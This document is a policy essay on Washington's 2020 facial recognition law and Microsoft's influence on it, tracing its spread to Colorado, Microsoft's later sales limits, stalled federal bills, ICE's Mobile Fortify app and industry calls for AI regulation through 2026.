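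The report must also explain how the office will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. The law does not define the rate. If the rate means false matches per comparison, 1% is far too loose for identification, since a search against 300,000 stored faces at that rate would return 3,000 wrong people.

The public can comment, and the office must hold at least three community meetings and "consider" what people say. It must publish the final report at least 90 days before using the software and update it every two years. If it wants to use the software for a new purpose, it must consult the public again. But the law doesn't give the council power to reject the report, and an agency with an existing contract could skip this stage until the contract came up for renewal.

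Before using the software for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the office must test it in working conditions. Staff need training in the software's limits and in how to act on its results. The office must also require the vendor to let outsiders test the software. If they find material unfair differences between groups, the vendor has 90 days to draw up and start a plan to reduce them.

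Once the system is running, a trained person who can change the outcome must oversee those significant decisions. Agencies need a warrant to conduct ongoing surveillance, identify people in real time or close to it, or persistently track an unnamed face. They don't need one in emergencies, or if they have a court order to find missing people or identify the dead. Police may not run a sketch through the software. Agencies must tell defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them.

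The law does not require a warrant for the sheriff's project, which searches stills against mugshots. GeekWire obscured this by reporting on the day of signing that police would need a warrant to use the software in investigations. The Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) described a restriction to evidence of serious crimes, but that restriction was in an earlier version and is not in the final text.

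### How much of the law came from Smith

Five of Smith's seven proposals have a counterpart in the law, though often in altered form.

| Smith's proposal, December 2018 | SB 6280 |
|---|---|
| Vendors explain capabilities and limits | Section 3: the agency explains them in its accountability report |
| Vendors allow independent testing | Section 6: agencies must require this of their vendors |
| Trained people review consequential decisions | Sections 4 and 7: much the same, with a list of decisions |
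| Users obey existing discrimination law | Section 11: agencies may not apply the software to people because of race, religion, politics, immigration status and other traits |
| Businesses post a notice | No counterpart |
| Entering after seeing the notice counts as consent | No counterpart |
| Police need a court order or an emergency to track a specified person | Section 11: all agencies need a warrant or an emergency, for live identification as well as tracking |

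The testing section repeats Smith's phrase "application programming interface or other technical capability". The January version of the bill also used his definition of an emergency, "imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury", which the final text replaced with the standard legal term, "exigent circumstances". The matching language and the lobbying leave little doubt that Microsoft's December proposals shaped the law.

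Opponents at the House hearing said small developers who build systems only for governments would struggle to comply with the testing rule. They asked that taking part in NIST's tests be enough to satisfy it.

Other parts of the law came from elsewhere. The House added the three community meetings and the disclosure of bias complaints. The sole-basis rule matches, almost word for word, the one in what remained of the ACLU's bill in the House in 2019. The warrant requirement for live identification goes beyond anything Smith proposed in December and answers part of the objection that his rule would let a government scan everybody. The ACLU of Washington still maintained that agencies could watch whole crowds "without any restrictions". That claim is too strong for live identification but closer to the truth for recordings, because police may film a crowd and search the faces later without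 a warrant, provided they do not track anyone or pick people out for attending a lawful event. The law does not define how much time must pass before a search is no longer "near real-time".

The July post is much harder to credit for the law. In it, Smith asked Congress for a law but offered no rules for anyone to copy. Microsoft's lobbyists could have brought the same text to the state capital even if he had published nothing. Legislators also had other reasons to act, since they were considering a moratorium bill and cities such as San Francisco were passing bans. The post may have helped by making regulation respectable in the industry, but nothing in the legislative record shows that Washington's law depended on it.

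### Private companies

The largest part of Smith's plan left out of the law was the regulation of business. SB 6281 would have required shops to disclose their use of facial recognition, and companies to get a person's permission before adding their face to a database, unless that person was suspected of a specific crime such as shoplifting. Microsoft supported this and wrote that consent should not be "just a footnote buried in legal jargon". Thirteen months earlier, Smith had proposed that walking past a sign should count as consent, so the company's position had moved somewhat closer to that of its critics.

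SB 6281 died because the two chambers could not agree on who would enforce it, as Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020) explains. The House wanted residents to be able to sue companies, and the Senate wanted to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

Washington later regulated some facial data through a separate law, the My Health My Data Act. The act covers face images from which software can extract a template, requires opt-in consent and lets people sue, according to November 2023 slides from the state's privacy office. The slides contrast the act with an older biometrics law that excluded photographs and allowed no private suits.

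### Human review, arrests and enforcement

The ACLU of Washington called meaningful human review "a deeply flawed concept" because people tend to defer to a computer's output. The group was especially alarmed that the law's list of reviewable decisions includes access to housing, health care, food and water. In its view, the law allows an agency to use facial recognition to deny people these things as long as somebody signs off.

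Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin, who studies human reviewers of automated decisions, told Quartz that oversight matters, but that how well reviewers catch mistakes depends on their time and training. Washington's law requires training but sets no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't tell reviewers what to compare or make agencies count how often reviewers overrule the software, which would be an easy way to find out whether they are really checking its results. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University suggested tying the review to existing professional standards for comparing face images. That would fix the vagueness about what to compare, but it wouldn't address De-Arteaga's other objection, that a face is an unjustified basis for many of these decisions.

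The sole-basis rule has a similar weakness, as the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 illustrates. Software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a still of a shoplifter. A security contractor who had watched the footage, but had not seen the theft, then picked him out of a photo line-up. The police nominally had two pieces of evidence, but the second depended on the first, because a witness is likely to pick the lookalike from a line-up built around one. Washington's rule requires other, lawfully obtained evidence, but does not require that evidence to be independent of the match.

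The House committee had also wanted to bar police from treating a match alone as reasonable suspicion, the lower standard that permits a brief stop, but the final law does not address this.

SB 6280 also sets no penalty for breaking any of its rules. The ACLU's 2019 bill would have kept illegally obtained matches out of court and let people claim damages. The ACLU of Washington wrote that if agencies ignore SB 6280, "nothing will happen to them". A defence lawyer could still argue that evidence should be excluded because of a breach, but the law contains no explicit rule requiring this.

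### The vetoed task force and the law in practice

Inslee vetoed one section of the law, which would have created a task force to study the technology's accuracy and harms and report by September 2021. Eight seats were for advocates for communities affected by surveillance, and two were for companies that make facial recognition. Inslee called the task force's purpose very important but said the budget contained no money for it. The ACLU of Washington said the veto removed the last "semblance of community oversight". It also removed the body best placed to tell the legislature whether the new rules were working. Smith, who had wanted lawmakers to start small and learn, praised the law that day as an "early and important model".

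In August 2023 the state's chief information officer announced in Kehoe (2023), *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, that his agency might offer residents an optional face or voice login for government services. The agency had already spoken to the state's equity office and its department of services for the blind, and it promised to follow the full procedure if it went ahead with facial recognition. This was an easy case for the law's process because the login would verify the identity of willing users. The law did get the agency to disclose the idea before it had chosen a product.

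Before the law passed, a records request by the ACLU of Washington found that dozens of police agencies in the state had access to some form of facial recognition. Police compliance with the law is harder to track because local forces file their notices with their own city or county councils. A resident who wants to know how many have complied has to check each council.

### Copies in other states

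Quartz found nearly identical language on human review in bills in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota, which Microsoft had also lobbied for. Spivack saw the similarity as evidence of the technology companies' influence, and thought that moving early let the companies head off bans. Influence over the drafts did not always lead to laws, however. California's bill, AB 2261, stalled in committee in June 2020, and Maryland had no law on police use until 2024.

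In 2022, Colorado passed Senate Bill 22-113, which closely resembles Washington's law. Its provisions on accountability reports, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Notice of intent to use facial recognition service*, follow Washington's clause by clause, with the same requirements for three public meetings, 90 days' publication and updates every two years, and the same 1% error threshold. Both laws also contain the same drafting mistake. Washington's report must describe "what decision or decisions will be used to make or support" the software, and Colorado's must describe "What decision will be used to make or support the facial recognition service", although it is the software that supports the decisions. Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have made this mistake independently, so Colorado's must have worked from Washington's text or from a source that both used.

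The two laws differ more on surveillance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022), Colorado's police may track people or identify them live with a warrant, or without one where this is "necessary to develop leads in an investigation". That exception, which Washington's law lacks, could cover much ordinary detective work. Colorado was stricter in other respects. It did not exempt existing contracts from the accountability report, and it barred public schools from signing most new contracts for facial recognition until July 2025. It also kept its task force, which is due to run until September 2027.

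The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB22-113* (2022) lists the speakers at the Senate committee hearing in February 2022, and Microsoft is not among them. Three people spoke in favour, including Margot Kaminski, a law professor. The police chiefs' association asked for amendments. The only outright opponent was Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, who had also opposed Washington's bill. Legislators often borrow from other states' laws, and Washington's was public by 2022. The shared text therefore shows that Microsoft's ideas reached Colorado, but not that the company brought them there.

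Other governments went further. By November 2023, American cities, counties and states had more than 20 bans in place, according to slides from Washington's privacy office. Other states, like Washington, regulated the technology without banning it. Maryland's 2024 law limits police searches to a list of serious crimes. Montana's Senate Bill 397, from 2023, generally requires police to get a warrant before any facial recognition search, such as comparing a security camera still with stored photographs.

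## Microsoft's own limits, Congress and later calls for AI regulation, 2019 to 2026

State laws like these do not bind federal agencies, and Smith had asked for a national law. Meanwhile, Microsoft decided for itself which customers to refuse. Smith described some of those decisions in 2019, in remarks excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*.

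Microsoft refused to supply facial recognition to a California police agency that wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras to check the face of anyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. It reasoned that because the software's training pictures were mostly of white men, officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than other people. It also declined to put the software on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, which rates political liberty, considered not free. It agreed to supply an American prison, where it expected the use to stay limited and to improve safety.

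These cases gave outsiders a better idea of Microsoft's standard than the July 2018 post had. But Microsoft refused the California agency because the software was inaccurate, a problem that better training data can reduce. Accurate software would still have let the agency scan every driver it stopped. Smith did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot check whether it bought a similar system from another company.

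Microsoft was more willing to sell to federal police. According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, the company pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Neither a law nor Microsoft had blocked the sale, but the agency had not bought the technology by November 2018, partly because it worried about the criticism the FBI had drawn for using facial recognition.

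### The June 2020 pledge

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew from the police market within a week. IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition for the foreseeable future, and Amazon barred police from using its product for a year, a pause it later extended indefinitely. On 11 June, a day after Amazon, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". He also said that Microsoft had no such sales at the time, according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020).

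Smith restated his competition premise while making the pledge, warning that the country would be poorly served if all the responsible companies "cede this market to those who are not prepared to take a stance". Microsoft was itself ceding the market by making the pledge, but the attached condition made the withdrawal temporary, and Smith used it to argue for a federal law.

The ACLU (2020) welcomed the decision, "as little and as late as it may be", and told Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would legitimise police use. It also asked whether the decision covered federal agencies. Six days after Smith announced it, an ACLU lawyer quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Facial Recognition Stance* (2020) complained that Microsoft refused to answer.

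### Microsoft's terms since 2022

In June 2022, Microsoft tightened access to its facial recognition service for all customers. Its Limited Access policy required new customers to apply before using the service and explain what they wanted it for. Existing customers had a year to win approval or lose access. Microsoft also retired features that guessed a person's emotions, age or gender, apart from some uses for people with disabilities. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested Microsoft's gender classification four years earlier in *Gender Shades*.

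Microsoft added a further restriction in 2024 to the terms for Azure OpenAI Service, through which its business customers use OpenAI's language models. Some of those models can interpret images, so a customer might try to use one to recognise faces. The *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbade facial recognition "by or for a police department in the United States". It also forbade police anywhere in the world to use live facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The terms did not restrict other police uses. A week earlier, the police supplier Axon had launched a program that uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports from body camera audio. Quartz found it unclear whether the launch and the restriction were connected.

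The wording on police has since narrowed. The code of conduct that Microsoft issued in April 2025 for all its AI services bars facial recognition for "a state or local police department in the United States". The company's guidance for its Face API had the same limit in mid-2026. On a plain reading, the ban does not cover the FBI, the DEA or ICE, which is the outcome the ACLU feared when it raised the question in 2020.

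Federal agencies must still follow Microsoft's other rules. They have to apply for access, and Microsoft approves only listed uses. Governments may use the software to verify identities, control entry to buildings, find missing people or respond to emergencies that threaten someone's life or risk serious injury. The emergency test is close to the one in Smith's 2018 proposals. Governments may also use the software to help prosecute or defend an adult suspect whom police have already caught. The list does not include a detective's ordinary search for an unknown suspect. The ban on live identification with mobile cameras covers "any law enforcement globally", so it would stop a federal agent from using Microsoft's software to identify strangers on the street with a phone.

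These limits are more specific than Smith's 2018 principles, but Microsoft can still change them. Its registration terms leave access to the company's "sole discretion" and do not provide for outside inspection of how it decides. The condition for ending the police ban has also changed slightly. Smith asked for a national law, while the mid-2026 guidance refers to "strong regulation, grounded in human rights", which a state could arguably enact.

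### Did restraint achieve anything?

Police who wanted facial recognition after June 2020 could still buy it. NIST had tested algorithms from 45 companies in 2018, and most of them had made no pledge. Clearview AI, a New York company that built its database by copying photographs from websites, had told the New York Times in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its software in the past year. The refusals by Microsoft and two other companies did not keep the technology from the police, so Smith was right on this narrow point.

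Smith was less right about how companies affect one another. In June 2020, IBM's withdrawal made it harder for Amazon and Microsoft to carry on as before, when public anger had already made selling riskier. A simple model of competition, in which each vendor decides alone and sells because its rival will, leaves out this influence. The refusals also gave campaigners an argument. The ACLU told legislators that they could no longer deny the danger when even the makers would not sell. Determining whether the withdrawals slowed police adoption would require counting police contracts before and after June 2020, including those with smaller vendors.

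### What Congress did

Congress has not passed the law that Smith asked for. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on facial recognition, as IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) notes. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* was still listing options for Congress. It could keep overseeing the technology's spread or leave regulation to the states. It could also require standard tests of the systems that federal agencies buy, assign responsibility for errors, or make companies tell people when they collect face data. Smith had proposed independent testing and public notice in December 2018.

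The delay has continued despite expert advice. Smith had wanted a commission to educate Congress, and by 2024 both the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and the US Commission on Civil Rights had published recommendations. Both wanted NIST to do more testing. The National Academies also wanted enforceable standards for image quality and error rates, with stricter thresholds for riskier uses, which is further than Smith was ready to go in 2018. Newer evidence also supports testing in working conditions. A system must detect a face before it can match it, and in a 2025 study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, some current systems that relied on older, freely available methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people in certain realistic tests.

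Facial recognition is difficult to define in law. The research service warns that a broad definition in a bill meant to ban surveillance could also cover phones that unlock for their owners, while a narrow one may miss products that vendors develop later. Bills in the current Congress define the technology in incompatible ways. But legislators in Washington and Colorado agreed on definitions and passed laws, so the difficulty of drafting one is at most part of the reason Congress has not.

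The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, the bill reintroduced most often, is stricter than anything Smith proposed. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and his allies introduced it on 25 June 2020, two weeks after Microsoft's pledge (EPIC, *Bill to Ban Face Surveillance Introduced in Congress*, 2020). It failed to advance, and they reintroduced it in the next session (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023).

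The latest version, from September 2026, would stop federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical traits until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also keep unlawfully obtained matches out of court, let people sue, and tie some federal grants to states and cities adopting similar moratoriums. IANS lists only Democrats as sponsors and cosponsors.

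The Facial Recognition Act of 2025, a bill closer to Smith's ideas, would have NIST test police systems every year for accuracy and bias. It has not become law either, so Congress has passed neither the moratorium the ACLU wanted nor the moderate rules Microsoft preferred.

Courts have moved further on some points. In June 2026 New Jersey's supreme court ruled that the state must tell a defendant about any use of facial recognition in the investigation, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*. The same month the US Supreme Court held that geofence searches, in which police ask a company which phones were near a certain place, intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. That ruling supports the analogy between tracking phones and tracking faces that Smith based his court-order rule on, though it does not regulate facial recognition.

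### Mobile Fortify

Meanwhile the executive branch expanded its own use of facial recognition. A rule that took effect in December 2025 extended it at the border to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country. Inside the country, ICE agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which tries to identify the person, often from a hurried photograph taken outdoors.

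According to the Congressional Research Service, ICE does not have to let people refuse a scan, and it keeps each photograph for 15 years. CBP may keep photographs of citizens for up to 12 hours. In a Minnesota lawsuit, a US citizen alleges that ICE agents detained him after repeatedly trying to scan his face.

Nine senators wrote to ICE in September 2025 to ask who had built the Mobile Fortify app, whether anyone had tested it on blurred or badly lit pictures, and whether agents could use it at protests. Letters published by Sen. Edward Markey's office (2025) show that ICE missed the October deadline and had not replied by 3 November. The senators also cited the case of a citizen whom ICE had wrongly held for 30 hours that April because of a mistaken "biometric confirmation", but they did not attribute that error to the app.

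One answer came from Wired, which reported in January 2026 that an official inventory of the department's AI systems listed the vendor as NEC, the Japanese company whose products police were already buying in 2018. This is good evidence for Smith's premise about competition, because Microsoft's terms would forbid this use of its own software and the government got the technology from another company. It also shows that Congress would need a statute to supervise the executive branch as he hoped, since an agency can ignore letters from senators.

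In February 2026 Markey, Jayapal and others introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. The bill would bar ICE and CBP from acquiring or using facial recognition, make them delete data already collected, and let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office. The bill has not stopped ICE from sharing facial recognition with local police. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Some local police already had access by then, according to Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). A local force that Microsoft won't serve may therefore get facial recognition from the federal government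 without buying anything. Senators have also objected to a Homeland Security proposal for biometric smart glasses, according to *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*, from Sen. Jeff Merkley's office.

### From facial recognition to AI in general

Companies had asked for rules on their own business before Smith's post. Theodore Vail, president of the American telephone company AT&T, accepted public regulation as a substitute for competition in the company's annual reports from 1907 onwards. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sold driver-assistance software, told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a rare case for regulating before harm occurs. Unlike them, Smith picked one product his company sold and, by December 2018, had proposed specific rules for it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for AI regulation in general terms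 in January 2020.

The calls for regulation became much more ambitious in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and Smith presented Microsoft's *Governing AI* on 25 May. Microsoft was by then OpenAI's largest investor.

| | Smith, 2018 (facial recognition) | Altman, May 2023 | Smith, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
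| **Permission to build or sell** | None needed | A licence above some level of capability, which the government could withdraw | A licence for the most capable models and the data centres that run them |
| **Government body** | A temporary commission to advise Congress | A new agency | A new agency for licensing, with existing agencies and courts handling most uses |
| **Checks on the product** | Outside groups test it and publish the results | Safety standards and independent audits | Tests before release, and "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure |

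The important change, shown in the first row, is that in 2023 Smith asked for something close to the approval before sale that he had left out in 2018, though only for a small class of models. The reasoning had also changed. In 2018 Smith argued about who has the authority to weigh safety against liberty, and about a market where companies lose business by holding back. Altman argued mostly from how much harm a very capable system might do, which would justify licensing even a company with no rivals. Smith kept more of the older case, because he still wanted companies to be legally accountable for how people use their products. Microsoft's 2023 report also gave the California refusal as an example of the company following its own AI standards, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

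The enthusiasm for licensing did not last. The Washington Post reported that Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous". The next month, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Views within Microsoft differed, as its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly argued that regulation done properly could speed up progress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. If the lobbying report is right, Microsoft's approach to state regulation had changed since 2018, when Smith expected a state to act first and thought that useful.

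By September 2026 some companies were again asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow the pace of development, and OpenAI joined the pledge. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading executives then signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. By Smith's reasoning in 2018, a voluntary accord would not be enough.

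### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see such appeals as attempts at regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually works this way. In Microsoft's case, the charge is that it asked for mild rules on facial recognition to forestall bans. The ACLU came close to saying so in 2020, when it described the company's response to the coalition's demand for a halt in sales as a campaign to legitimise police use. The charge against the 2023 proposals is that licensing would favour large companies, which can bear the expense more easily than new ones. Altman anticipated this objection and told senators that the rules should not burden small companies and open-source developers.

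Microsoft's defenders can answer that a public law, unlike a private principle, binds Microsoft as well as its rivals. A company can also have several reasons for wanting a law, and Smith may have been both worried about surveillance and pleased that a testing law would display his product's accuracy. A warrant requirement binds the police whatever the vendor's motives were. This reply is sound, but it defends only the rules that a company supports. Companies can also capture regulation by keeping rules out, and in Washington Microsoft lobbied against a moratorium and against certifying equal accuracy across skin tones.

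Microsoft's pledge not to sell facial recognition to police counts against the simplest version of the charge, that it backed Washington's law only to clear the way for police sales. It could have started selling to the state's police when the law took effect in July 2021, but its terms still forbid this. But the company had no police customers to lose in 2020, and the moratorium it fought in Washington would have stopped sales to every state and local agency, not only the police.

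Better evidence of Microsoft's sincerity would come from what it did once the threat of bans receded. A company that sincerely wanted a national law should have kept spending money and political favours to get one, and should have accepted provisions that hurt it. Federal lobbying disclosures are of limited help because they list the bills a company lobbied on but need not include its position. Drafts and internal messages from 2018 to 2020 would be more useful, especially any about what Microsoft would do if a legislature offered it a choice between a strict law and none.
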